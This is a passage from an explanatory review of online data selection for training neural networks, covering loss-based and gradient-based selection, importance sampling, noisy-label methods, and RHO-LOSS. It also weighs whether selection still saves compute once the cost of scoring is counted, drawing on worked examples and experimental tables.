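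Language models have the same problem. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questions and answers after replacing 20 per cent of the answers with answers to other questions. When they selected the examples with the highest loss, 43.6 per cent of the selected answers were wrong. They usually kept half of each batch, which would cap that share at 40 per cent, so either they kept fewer examples in this test or the figure is slightly too high.

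High-loss selection did poorly even without added errors. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on every example in the batch, its average accuracy on four tasks was 54.2 per cent. Training on the half with the highest losses gave 52.8 per cent, and the half with the largest gradients gave 52.7 per cent, both barely better than the 52.6 per cent from a random half.

### Outliers

An example with a correct label may have a high loss because the model has seen few others like it. Learning it helps only with the few held-out examples that resemble it. If a common type of image and a rare one have the same loss, training on the common one usually lowers average held-out loss more.

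To test this, Mindermann and colleagues kept all the images in 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and only 6 per cent of those in the other 80. Each common class was then about 17 times as likely to appear at test time as each rare one. Selection by loss or gradient size picked more images from the rare classes than random selection did.

Whether extra training on rare cases is a failure depends on the model's purpose. A rare disease contributes little to a medical classifier's average held-out loss, but missing it could seriously harm a patient. A developer who cares about such cases may want the extra training, provided the labels are right.

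### Why importance sampling suffers less

Gradient-norm sampling draws image I 43 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as uniform sampling, but multiplies its gradient by 0.47. This uses extra computation on the wrong label, but on average the image still supplies a fifth of the weight in the update, as it does in ordinary training. If training always picked the two examples with the highest losses, image I would supply more than half of the total push on the labels' logits. In Mindermann and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent wrong labels, training on the highest-loss examples ended at 28 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 for importance sampling and 85 for random order.

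The same weights make importance sampling match the average gradient of ordinary training, including the contribution from wrong labels. It can therefore make training faster, but it does not filter out noise.

The weights can also cause problems when the scores are out of date. Image E has a weight of 22.8, which is harmless as long as its gradient is tiny. Loshchilov and Hutter cite a warning from Geoffrey Hinton that an easy example can develop a large gradient while it is left out of training, and a large weight then gives the network "a shock". When they tried such weights with their stored losses on MNIST, validation accuracy got worse. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) monitors the problem during training with a measure that exceeds 1 when the sampling makes gradients noisier than uniform sampling would.

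### When high loss is a good guide

Picking high-loss examples is most useful when the labels are clean and data is plentiful. With clean labels, a good model could predict nearly every example. According to *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, a higher current loss means faster progress under a condition close to this one.

Sorscher and colleagues found that it is best to keep hard examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves this for a simplified setting, measuring the amount of data relative to the number of inputs. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) extends this kind of theory to account for whether the labels are correct, and derives conditions on the size and quality of the data under which a small selection beats the full dataset.

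High-loss selection can also help with hard cases. After ten epochs of Selective-Backprop, a network correctly classified 29 per cent of the test images at the 20th percentile of confidence, compared with 3 per cent after ordinary training.

Some language-model training methods give high-loss text more weight instead of selecting it. *DataFlex* (2026) describes one by Sow and colleagues that sped up training and improved the final results. *DomainPilot* (2026) objects that an example's loss reflects at least four things: how new the content is, how noisy it is, how difficult its subject is, and how unstable the loss is on short texts. Of these, only the newness of the content is a clear reason to train on the example more.

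Changing the weighting during training partly solves this problem. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) gives text with large gradients more weight early in training and less weight later, when a large gradient is more likely to indicate noise or an outlier. This fits the linear-regression formula from earlier, in which noisy examples do the most relative harm late in training.

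### Dropping confident predictions, right or wrong

*LACS* (Choi, 2026) drops the examples on which the model is most confident, without checking whether the model is right. When the model confidently disagrees with the label, the gradient is large, so loss-based selection would train on that example. Dropping it could help if the label is wrong, but could hurt if the model is wrong.

If c_i is the probability of the model's preferred class, LACS drops example i when

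c_i ≥ τ ln((1/n) Σ_j exp(c_j/τ)) + τ ln(1/ρ),

where n is the batch size and τ and ρ are settings. The threshold moves with the batch, and if the model is equally confident about every example, LACS drops none. In the five-image batch, the model gives I's other class a probability of 0.98, so its confidence is as high for I as for E. With τ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.7, the threshold is 0.96, and LACS drops both.

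On CIFAR-10, LACS skipped 29 per cent of the backward passes and reached 89.77 per cent accuracy. Ordinary training reached 89.82 per cent, and Selective-Backprop reached 89.55 per cent with about as many backward passes as LACS. In a separate test, LACS beat dropping the same number of images at random by 1.2 points. This supports the view of Yuan and colleagues, against M S and colleagues, that it matters which images training skips.

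The result is little evidence of whether LACS protects against wrong labels, because the model had confidently misclassified only about 2 per cent of the images that LACS dropped from this clean dataset. A version that dropped only images the model confidently classified correctly did at least as well. In a short language-model run, LACS ended with a higher held-out loss than ordinary training (1.569 compared with 1.520).

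### Checking whether other examples agree

Chen and colleagues treat each example's gradient as a signal shared with other examples plus noise of its own. A long gradient can come from either, which explains why selecting by gradient size rewards noise. Their method, LOOM, measures how well each gradient g_j agrees with the average gradient of the *other* examples in the batch:

c_j = (1/(B − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} g_i · g_j.

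For example, suppose three correctly labelled examples have the gradients (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) and (0.8, 0), and a mislabelled one has (−0.5, 3). If each example's score is the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of the others, the correctly labelled examples score 0.62, 0.22 and 0.40. The mislabelled one scores −0.47, even though its gradient is by far the longest. If the average included the example itself, as in older methods that match the batch gradient, the mislabelled one would get the highest score, 1.96.

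LOOM also takes account of overlap between examples and gives the selected ones different weights. When 20 per cent of the answers were wrong, only 3.6 per cent of the examples it selected had wrong answers. Without added errors, Llama-3.1-8B reached an average accuracy of 56.5 per cent with LOOM, compared with 54.2 per cent when trained on the whole batch. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 70.9 and 68.5 per cent. LOOM computes every gradient before choosing, so it improves each step but does not avoid backward passes on examples the model has already learnt.

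Relying on agreement disadvantages rare material. When Chen and colleagues pooled their four training sets, LOOM gave too little weight to the smallest set, which supplied 5 per cent of the data, until they computed the averages separately for each source. They warn that LOOM could also give less weight to minority dialects and uncommon viewpoints.

### Choosing low losses instead

Researchers who work with noisy labels often train on the examples with the lowest losses instead. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes this "small-loss" rule as widely adopted, because examples with low losses are more likely to have correct labels. It also points out that the share of wrong labels varies between batches and is hard to estimate, so it is hard to know how many examples to drop.

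The rule brings back the redundancy that loss-based selection removes. In the five-image batch, it would choose E and H and skip F as well as the mislabelled I.

The rule also works only for part of training. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) explains that selection must start after the network has learnt the correct labels but before it begins to memorise the wrong ones. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) found that loss identified clean examples well only early in training. Counting how often the network had got each example wrong worked throughout, even after the network had fitted the wrong labels.

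Selecting low-loss examples can remove whole classes if they are hard to learn. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other, on images of skin lesions with 20 per cent label noise. Early in training, the method discarded every correctly labelled image in two of the classes, and its accuracy on both was zero.

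## How are examples chosen by their expected effect on held-out loss?

The best-known method, RHO-LOSS, scores each example by its loss under the current model minus its loss under a second model trained only on held-out data. An example the current model has already learnt scores low because its loss is already small, and a mislabelled one scores low because its loss is high under both models. Mindermann and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that it reached high accuracy in fewer training steps than random order on every dataset in their main comparison, and that wrong labels hardly affected it. They did not compare it with a paced curriculum, so the evidence that it improves on one is indirect.

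### Training on the held-out data instead

Measuring every candidate's effect directly would take far too much computation. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, explain a shortcut. A small training step on example x lowers the loss on a held-out example z by approximately

η ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(z),

where η is the learning rate and the dot is the dot product of the two gradients. The product is the same in either order, so a step on z would lower the loss on x by about the same amount.

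In the line-fitting example from earlier, point P has x = 1 and y = 2, point Q has x = 0.5 and y = 1, and the slope starts at 0 with η = 0.1. A step on P lowers Q's loss from 1 to 0.64, a drop of 0.36. A step on Q lowers P's loss from 4 to 3.61, a drop of 0.39. The formula predicts a drop of 0.4 in both cases.

Training briefly on the held-out data once, to see which candidates' losses fall, is therefore enough. Jain and colleagues used this method to choose fine-tuning data for language models from a pool of 36,864 examples. In most of their experiments, the selected data gave a lower test loss than data chosen by competing methods. However, the approximation holds only for small steps, and the candidates' losses must be remeasured as the model changes.

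### Deriving the score from Bayes' rule

Mindermann and colleagues reach the same symmetry through probability theory, without assuming small steps. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, H the held-out set and (x, y) a candidate with input x and label y. An ideal Bayesian learner updates its beliefs perfectly on whatever it sees. It can work out the probability of all the labels together in two ways, by learning the candidate first or the held-out set first:

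p(y | x, D) · p(H | D and (x, y)) = p(H | D) · p(y | x, D and H).

Here p(H | …) stands for the probability of the held-out labels given their inputs. The equation assumes that seeing an input without its label does not change the predictions for other inputs. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

(loss on H now) − (loss on H after learning the candidate) = L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; D and H).

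The left side is the amount by which training on the candidate would reduce held-out loss. The right side is the candidate's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model that has also learnt the held-out set, so it can be computed without first training on the candidate.

Suppose the held-out set is a single image. The current model gives its label a probability of 0.5 and the candidate's label a probability of 0.4. If learning the held-out label would raise the candidate's probability to 0.6, then learning the candidate must raise the held-out label's probability to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75. Learning either label therefore lowers the loss on the other by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

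### Three approximations

Neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, and retraining a second model on D and H after every step would be very slow. RHO-LOSS therefore makes three approximations:

- ordinary gradient descent replaces Bayesian inference;
- the second model trains only on the held-out set and stays fixed, so each example's loss under it needs computing only once;
- this holdout model is smaller than the model being trained.

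RHO-LOSS scores each example by its *reducible holdout loss*, the current loss minus the *irreducible loss*. The irreducible loss is the example's loss under the holdout model.

To see how much these approximations alter the ranking, the team computed a nearly exact version of the score, using an ensemble of five networks trained to convergence after every batch. This was feasible only on an easy dataset, so they used QMNIST, which is MNIST with extra digits. They gave 10 per cent of the images random labels and duplicated some of the data. Then they added the approximations one at a time and compared the rankings within each batch during the first epoch.

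| Version of the score | Rank correlation with the nearly exact version |
|---|---|
| One network instead of five, still trained to convergence | 0.75 |
| One training step per batch | 0.76 |
| Fixed holdout model | 0.63 |
| Fixed holdout model with a quarter of the parameters | 0.51 |

By the last row, the agreement is only moderate. The versions disagree partly because each trains on its own selections, which makes the models increasingly different. Deng, Cui and Zhu (2023), in *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection*, still object that the approximations weaken the theoretical case for the method.

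However, Mindermann and colleagues found that the less exact score, which keeps the holdout model fixed, led to higher final accuracy. They compared it with a version whose holdout model kept learning from the selected data, as the derivation requires. On CIFAR-10, the updated version was faster at first, reaching 60 per cent accuracy in 13 epochs instead of 18, but it stalled at 88 per cent, while the fixed version reached 90. On CIFAR-100, the updated version stalled at 43 per cent, while the fixed version reached 60.

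The paper gives two reasons why updating the holdout model during training may make selection worse. First, if the method selects a mislabelled image, a holdout model that also trains on it will give it a lower loss too. The difference between the two models' losses then stays large, and the method selects the image again. Second, the selected data fill gaps in the current model's knowledge, not the holdout model's, so the holdout model gradually gets worse. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels, the updated version selected more mislabelled images late in training, and the holdout model's accuracy fell. The derivation explains why the score is sensible, but the method evidently works without following it closely.

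### The algorithm

With the irreducible losses stored, each training step needs only the current losses:

1. Train a small model on the held-out set and keep the version with the lowest validation loss.
2. Record its loss on every training example.
3. Draw a large batch at random, for example 320 examples.
4. Compute the current model's loss on each of them.
5. Subtract the stored irreducible losses.
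6. Train on the 32 examples with the highest scores.
7. Return to step 3.

This method is online batch selection with a different score. Like other rules that keep a fixed proportion of each batch, it keeps training when there is nothing left worth learning, because it always selects the top tenth of the batch, even if every score is close to zero.

The method doesn't strictly need a separate held-out set, because the experimenter can split the training data in half, train a small model on each half, and use each model to score the half it has not seen. The experimenter can also reuse one holdout model for many training runs. An experiment on web images used the same holdout model for 40 runs with five network designs.

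An earlier version of the method, which Mindermann and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2021, gave the small model a larger role. They called the selection rule Goldilocks Selection, because it selects examples that are "just right", and called the version with a small model GoldiProx. They trained the small model on batches chosen by the rule, then trained a larger model on the same sequence of batches. On CIFAR-10, the larger network learnt faster from this sequence than from random batches, even though it had a very different design and used 29 times as much computation per image as the small one.

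### One batch of four images

Suppose an animal-and-vehicle classifier has to choose one image from a batch of four. The losses here are invented.

| Image | Current loss | Irreducible loss | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered: a clear picture of a horse | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Learnable: a deer half hidden by trees | 1.60 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Mislabelled: a frog with the label "truck" | 4.20 | 4.50 | −0.30 |
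| Outlier: an aeroplane seen from inside the cockpit | 2.90 | 2.60 | 0.30 |

An easy-first rule picks the horse, which has the lowest loss under both models. A rule that favours the highest current loss picks the mislabelled frog. RHO-LOSS picks the deer, because a model trained on other deer predicts it well and the current model doesn't yet.

The frog's irreducible loss is high because it is labelled as a truck, and nothing in the held-out data supports that label. The aeroplane is labelled correctly, but its irreducible loss is also high because the held-out set contains few cockpit views. Two of the scores are negative, which is possible because the irreducible loss is the loss of one particular model, often a weak one, rather than the lowest loss a model could reach.

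The scores change as training proceeds. Once the model has learnt the deer and the deer's loss has fallen to 0.30, the deer scores zero and the aeroplane comes first. If the model later forgets the horse and the horse's loss rises to 0.90, the horse scores 0.85 and the model trains on it again. A cumulative curriculum guards against forgetting by repeating all the easy examples, while this rule repeats only those whose loss has risen.

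RHO-LOSS can still treat a correctly labelled example like a mislabelled one, because a small holdout model may fail on an example that a larger model could learn.

### Results on seven datasets

Mindermann and colleagues used QMNIST mainly to study the approximations and different kinds of noise. Their main comparison covered six other datasets:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100;
- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more images;
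- Clothing-1M, with over a million pictures of clothes from the web in 14 classes, many of them wrongly labelled;
- SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment;
- CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not.

The table gives the number of epochs each method needed to reach a target accuracy, with its final accuracy in brackets. "Noise" means that the team gave 10 per cent of the training images random labels. The second-to-last column shows a baseline that picks the examples with the lowest irreducible loss and ignores the current model.

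| Dataset and target | Random order | Highest loss | Largest gradient | Importance sampling | Lowest irreducible loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M, 69% | 30 (70%) | never (65%) | never (64%) | 9 (70%) | never (48%) | 2 (72%) |
| CIFAR-10, 87.5% | never (87%) | 129 (90%) | never (61%) | 139 (89%) | never (60%) | 65 (91%) |
| CIFAR-10 with noise, 85% | never (85%) | never (28%) | never (23%) | never (84%) | never (62%) | 49 (91%) |
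| CIFAR-100, 52.5% | 133 (54%) | never (42%) | never (42%) | 132 (55%) | never (43%) | 77 (61%) |
| CIFAR-100 with noise, 47.5% | 116 (50%) | never (4%) | never (4%) | 142 (48%) | never (43%) | 65 (60%) |
| CINIC-10, 77.5% | 97 (80%) | never (36%) | never (50%) | 64 (82%) | never (60%) | 38 (83%) |
| CINIC-10 with noise, 67.5% | 38 (78%) | never (16%) | never (16%) | 35 (79%) | never (64%) | 17 (82%) |
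| SST-2, 90% | 6 (90%) | never (87%) | 4 (91%) | never (89.7%) | never (83%) | 3 (92%) |
| CoLA, 80% | never (76%) | never (78%) | never (79%) | never (78%) | never (69%) | 39 (80%) |

RHO-LOSS was fastest in every row and had the highest final accuracy. The largest gain was on Clothing-1M, where it reached 69 per cent accuracy after 2 epochs, while random order took 30. It was 18 times as fast on average across five network designs. The holdout model for this dataset had trained on only a tenth of the images and was itself only 62 per cent accurate. The speedup was closer to a factor of two on the clean image datasets.

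Random labels lowered final accuracy by two to four percentage points with random order and by at most one with RHO-LOSS. Training on the examples with the highest loss reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42 per cent without the noise to 4 per cent with it, after similarly poor results on noisy CIFAR-10. On QMNIST, selection by loss or gradient size also got worse with less artificial noise, such as swapped labels between digits that networks often confuse, or digits with more than one plausible reading. RHO-LOSS did not get worse with either.

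The selected examples fit this explanation. RHO-LOSS picked fewer mislabelled images than random order did, and somewhat fewer images from rare classes. Like the other methods, it also picked fewer images that the model already classified correctly, though this is only a rough sign that the methods avoided examples the model had already learnt.

A small holdout model sped up training at least as much as a large one. The small model was a simple network with 21 times fewer parameters than the ResNet-18 it replaced, and it was 7 to 11.5 percentage points less accurate than the model being trained. It also helped six of the seven designs tested on CIFAR-10, all except VGG-11. Even a weak model has a high loss on wrong labels, which may be most of what is needed for a useful score.

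By contrast, four rules that used the current model's uncertainty instead of a holdout model sped up training on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Three came from *active learning*, which aims to decide which unlabelled examples are worth labelling. The fourth also used the label, subtracting the model's uncertainty from its loss.

The team ran these experiments with default settings instead of tuning them, so random order may not have performed at its best. They also counted training steps but not the compute used to score ten candidates for each one trained on. Some later tests that included this compute found no gain.

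### How much came from the extra data?

On the CIFAR datasets, every method trained on half the images, and RHO-LOSS used the other half to train its holdout model. It therefore benefited indirectly from labels that training in random order did not use. Other experiments removed this advantage by giving RHO-LOSS and random order the same images. They trained one holdout model on each half of the data and used it to score the other half.

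RHO-LOSS still learnt faster than random order. It reached 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 47 epochs instead of 177, 65 per cent on CIFAR-100 in 87 instead of 142, and 80 per cent on CINIC-10 in 70 instead of 146. Its advantage in final accuracy was smaller than in the main comparison, falling from seven points to 0.3 on CIFAR-100 (68.1 against 67.8 per cent) and from four points to 1.4 on CIFAR-10. The extra labels probably explain part of this change, but perhaps not all of it, because both methods also had more images to train on than before.

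Clothing-1M doesn't have this problem. The holdout model used a tenth of the training images, and random order trained on all of them.

### Skipping noisy examples but not mastered ones

In these experiments, the baseline that picks examples with the lowest irreducible loss comes closest to testing whether easy examples waste compute. It avoids noisy examples, as an easy-first curriculum does at the start, but it cannot drop examples that the model has already learnt. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60 per cent, compared with 87 for random order and 91 for RHO-LOSS. Its final accuracy was also lower than that of random order on all the other datasets, with and without added noise.

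This baseline differs from RHO-LOSS only in that it leaves out the current model's loss. Adding it raised final accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 31 points, so avoiding noise cannot be the whole reason RHO-LOSS works.

The baseline has no pacing, however, so it restricts the training data much more than a real curriculum, which would add the harder images over time. Its scores never change, and it takes the 32 easiest images from every random 320. An image among the easiest 5 per cent is almost certain to be selected whenever it is drawn, while one that is 15 per cent of the way down the ranking is selected less than once in a hundred draws. The network therefore trained repeatedly on roughly the easiest tenth of the data and hardly ever on the rest.

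The low accuracy thus has two causes, repeating what the network has learnt and never showing it anything else, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The second could account for much of the gap. In *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, a ResNet-18 reached about 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs on the easiest 10,000 images. The baseline's effective pool was about a quarter of that size. Comparing the baseline with random-order training on a pool as small as its own would have helped to separate the two causes.

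In the 2021 workshop version, Mindermann and colleagues ran a milder form of this test, training a small network for a few epochs with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. Choosing examples with low irreducible loss avoided the wrong labels but did no better than random order. They attributed this to the method having no way to avoid examples that are too easy.

*REDUCR* (Bankes, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2023) gives similar evidence about the current loss. The method extends RHO-LOSS to protect the classes on which a model does worst. When the researchers removed parts of its score one at a time, accuracy on the worst class of CINIC-10 fell most without the current model's loss.

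### The missing curriculum baseline

Mindermann and colleagues did not compare RHO-LOSS with a paced curriculum in the 2022 paper or its appendices. They also left curricula and some other methods out of the workshop version, explaining that such methods typically need too much computation before a short training run or do not aim to speed up training. Deng and colleagues did not include a curriculum in their comparison on CIFAR either.

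The lack of a comparison with an easy-to-hard curriculum may matter little on clean data, where random order gives a rough idea of how a curriculum would have done. With noisy labels, though, the easy-to-hard curricula of Wu and colleagues did much better than random order. A curriculum might therefore have closed much of the gap between random order and RHO-LOSS on Clothing-1M and the datasets with added label noise, where RHO-LOSS looks most impressive.

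The nearest later experiment puts a learnability score into a curriculum. Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, trained a small language model on separate text and measured its loss on each training document twice:

learnability = loss early in training − loss late in training.

Text scores low on learnability if it is easy from the start or stays unpredictable. The curriculum began with the most learnable 25 or 50 per cent of the documents and gradually added the rest, so it did not run from easy to hard. The order for training a model of 124 million parameters came from a proxy model of 82 million.

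Training in random order ended with an average held-out loss of 3.810 over seven kinds of text. Five of the six curriculum settings did slightly better, with losses between 3.794 and 3.802, which lowered perplexity by at most about 1.6 per cent. The sixth, which started with a quarter of the documents and took the whole run to add the others, ended at 3.840, worse than random order. All six settings of the reverse order also did worse than random order.

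Fan and Jaggi ranked the documents separately within each kind of text. When they ranked all the documents together, the curriculum started mostly with Wikipedia and general web pages, and the model got better at those but worse at code, scientific papers and questions from Stack Exchange. They did not compare their curriculum with RHO-LOSS itself or with an easy-first order. They also fixed the scores in advance, so the curriculum could not adjust once the larger model had learnt a document.

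### Replacing the holdout model

Later researchers have tried to avoid training a holdout model for each task. Deng and colleagues used CLIP, a large pretrained model that can classify images without training on the task's own labels, and combined its predictions with an estimate of the current model's uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, their method reached 52.5 per cent accuracy in 53 epochs, rather than the 77 that RHO-LOSS needed, and its final accuracy was two percentage points higher. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were nearly level. CLIP itself was only 41.6 per cent accurate on CIFAR-100, but it had learnt from far more images than any holdout set contains, which may explain part of the gain.

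Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, measured a language model's loss on a training answer with and without three similar held-out examples in the prompt. They used the difference as the example's score, in place of the reducible holdout loss. Low-scoring examples got less weight in training but were not dropped.

They then asked GPT-4o which model's answers were closer to the target answers. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 61 to 94 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and task. Against weights computed from RHO-LOSS scores, it won 46 to 57 per cent, so the two methods performed about equally well. By default, they computed their scores only once, before training. Most of the benefit in that setting must therefore have come from finding good or relevant examples, because fixed scores cannot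 reflect what the model learns during training.

### Minority groups

Mindermann and colleagues warn that selection could make a model work better or worse for minority groups. Models learn majority groups sooner, so RHO-LOSS may focus on minority examples earlier than random order would. But a small group contributes little to the average held-out loss, and the holdout model was trained on few examples from it, so the method may treat those examples as outliers.

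Bankes and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on its worst class. Their own method, REDUCR, trains a separate holdout model for each class and gives more weight to the classes on which the current model does badly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five or ten runs.

| Dataset | Worst class, random order | Worst class, RHO-LOSS | Worst class, REDUCR | All classes, random order | All classes, RHO-LOSS | All classes, REDUCR |
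|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 39.2 | 27.8 | 53.9 | 69.6 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| CINIC-10 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 74.7 | 76.7 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 80.3 |

On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst class by 11 points. Its accuracy on that class had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. The classes in Clothing-1M vary greatly in size, and the worst one is much rarer in the training data than in the test data. On the other datasets, RHO-LOSS did better than random order on the worst class as well. The risk of lower accuracy therefore seems greatest for groups that are both rare and hard to learn. These datasets classify objects and sentences, so the results may not carry over to groups of people within a class.

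Other selection methods can do more damage. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) studied methods that remove examples before training. One of them keeps the examples whose predictions fluctuate most during a trial run. Its average accuracy was among the best, but when it kept a tenth of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely.

Mindermann and colleagues suggest that if the held-out set represents all groups fairly, the score should favour examples that help the model do well on all of them, even when the training set is biased. In *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) built this idea into the derivation by assuming held-out data whose labels do not depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex. Such data rarely exist, so they used a pretrained model's predictions instead and added a correction for biases it might have picked up. They report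 that their method was more accurate and fairer than the methods they compared it with on image datasets with biased labels.

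## Does selection still save compute once its own cost is counted?

Selection rarely saves compute when the model being trained has to score every candidate itself, because scoring uses most or all of the compute that skipping steps saves. It has saved compute on very noisy data, and when scores that took little compute to produce were used to direct training towards a small set of better data. In the second case, much of the gain comes from changing what the model learns about, and less from skipping what it already knows.

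### The break-even point

Scoring an example by its loss takes one forward pass, about a third of the computation of training on it. If a method scores r candidates for each example it trains on, each training step takes about 1 + r/3 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

RHO-LOSS scores ten candidates for each one it trains on, which takes about as much compute as 3.3 training steps. Without spare machines, it must therefore cut the number of steps more than 4.3-fold before it saves anything.

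A program can reduce the compute to (r + 2)/3 by reusing the scoring pass for the examples it selects, but it must then keep the intermediate results for every candidate in memory. Scoring by exact gradients takes more compute, because each candidate also needs a backward pass. The table gives the compute for a selective step as a multiple of that for an ordinary step.

| Candidates per example trained on | Scored by loss | Scored by loss, reusing the forward pass | Scored by gradient, reusing the gradient |
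|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 10 |

Most of the speedups that Mindermann and colleagues reported are below the 4.3-fold needed to break even on computation, even before counting the cost of the holdout models. When RHO-LOSS and random order had the same images, RHO-LOSS cut the number of epochs 3.8-fold on CIFAR-10, 2.1-fold on CINIC-10 and 1.6-fold on CIFAR-100, so it used more computation than random order on all three. With wrong labels added to 10 per cent of the images, the speedup was about twofold on CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100. On noisy CIFAR-10, RHO-LOSS reached 75 per cent accuracy in 2.3 times fewer epochs, while random order never reached the higher target of 85 per cent.

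Clothing-1M, the large set of badly labelled web pictures, clears the threshold. The 15-fold cut in epochs for ResNet-50 should reduce computation about 3.5-fold. Mindermann and colleagues reported that RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of random order with 2.7 times fewer arithmetic operations, including those for training the holdout model. They wrote their program to save time rather than computation, so a more careful implementation might save more. The grammar dataset CoLA also clears the threshold, since RHO-LOSS reached 75 per cent accuracy after 3 epochs instead of 34.

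### A fixed time budget for BERT

*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known independent test of these methods. They pretrained a 120-million-parameter BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, for 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics processor. Random order, Selective-Backprop (which favours high-loss examples) and RHO-LOSS all had the same time budget, and the learning rate always fell to its final value just as the time ran out.

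Because running times vary between machines and even between runs on the same machine, the team measured the average time per step on one reference computer and multiplied it by the number of steps. They tuned each method's settings separately. They did not count the six hours spent training the holdout model or the time spent scoring the training data towards RHO-LOSS's budget, which worked in its favour.

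The main text source was C4, a large collection of web pages, and no run completed a full pass through it. The table gives the loss on held-out text and the average scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language-understanding tasks on which the team fine-tuned the finished models.

| Method | Held-out loss, 24 hours | GLUE, 6 hours | GLUE, 12 hours | GLUE, 24 hours | SuperGLUE, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
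| Random order | 2.10 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 58.6 |
| Selective-Backprop | 2.18 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 58.5 |
| RHO-LOSS | 2.16 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 58.7 |

Random order had the lowest held-out loss, by several times the variation between runs. It was also ahead on GLUE after 6 and 12 hours. After 24 hours, the differences on both sets of tasks were small enough to be due to chance. With a 12-hour budget, neither selection method beat random order on two other text collections, one of books and Wikipedia and the other a varied mixture that included code and mathematics.

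Kaddour and colleagues then ignored the time spent on scoring and gave every method the number of training steps that random order completes in 12 hours. With scoring time counted, RHO-LOSS, which scored ten candidates for each one it used, would have taken about 5.3 times as long as random order, somewhat more than the 4.3 times given by the arithmetic. Selective-Backprop would have taken 1.7 times as long.

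Even then, the held-out loss was 2.19 for RHO-LOSS, 2.21 for random order and 2.23 for Selective-Backprop. On GLUE, RHO-LOSS scored 77.2, slightly below random order at 77.8 and Selective-Backprop at 77.9.

The cost of scoring therefore cannot be the only reason that selection failed here. A run that never repeats a text has no old examples to skip. Each BERT example was also a sequence of 128 tokens that mixed easy and hard words, so average loss probably varies less between sequences than loss does between single images. The test covers only small models trained for up to a day, and none of its text was as noisy as the labels in Clothing-1M.

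### Comparing unfinished runs

Networks tend to reach their best performance only when the learning rate has fallen almost to zero. While it is still high, the parameters jump around a good solution without settling into it. Stopping a run halfway therefore gives a worse model than a shorter schedule could have produced with the same compute.

Suppose ordinary training takes 100 hours, and a new method completes the same number of steps in 60 hours by skipping some backward passes. Both reach about the same accuracy at the end. At hour 60, the new method looks far better because its learning rate has fallen to zero, while the learning rate of ordinary training, on a common cosine schedule, would still be about a third of its peak. A fair test would give ordinary training a schedule that also ends at hour 60, and the two might then perform equally well.

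Kaddour and colleagues found this problem in several papers, including the one introducing Selective-Backprop. The same mistake can make selection look worse than it is when selective steps take longer than ordinary ones, because the selective run is still unfinished when ordinary training ends.

### Time and computation

Mindermann and colleagues wanted to shorten training time rather than reduce total computation. A developer with spare machines would normally use them to train on larger batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches hardly speed up training. The developer can instead use those machines to score examples. Each holds a copy of the model and computes losses for the next candidates while the main machines train. In principle, a training step with selection then takes little longer than one without, until sending the updated parameters to all the copies becomes the bottleneck.

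Scoring can also be faster because a forward pass can use less precise arithmetic than a backward pass. On suitable chips, this makes a forward pass about ten times as fast as a full training step, instead of three times. Scoring ten candidates then takes as long as one training step, which lowers the break-even point from 4.3 to 2. RHO-LOSS would then save time on CIFAR-10 and, narrowly, on CINIC-10, but not on CIFAR-100. Reusing losses from earlier epochs and sharing one holdout model across many training runs can also reduce the compute needed for selection.

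This defence is strong for noisy data, where training steps on selected examples help much more than steps on random ones. It is weaker for text like C4, where the BERT models gained almost nothing from selection even when the compute used for scoring wasn't counted.

### Matching the gradient of a target set

For larger models, researchers usually estimate an example's impact from gradients. The *target set* V is a small collection of held-out text that represents what the model should become good at. A step on document x lowers the average loss on V by approximately

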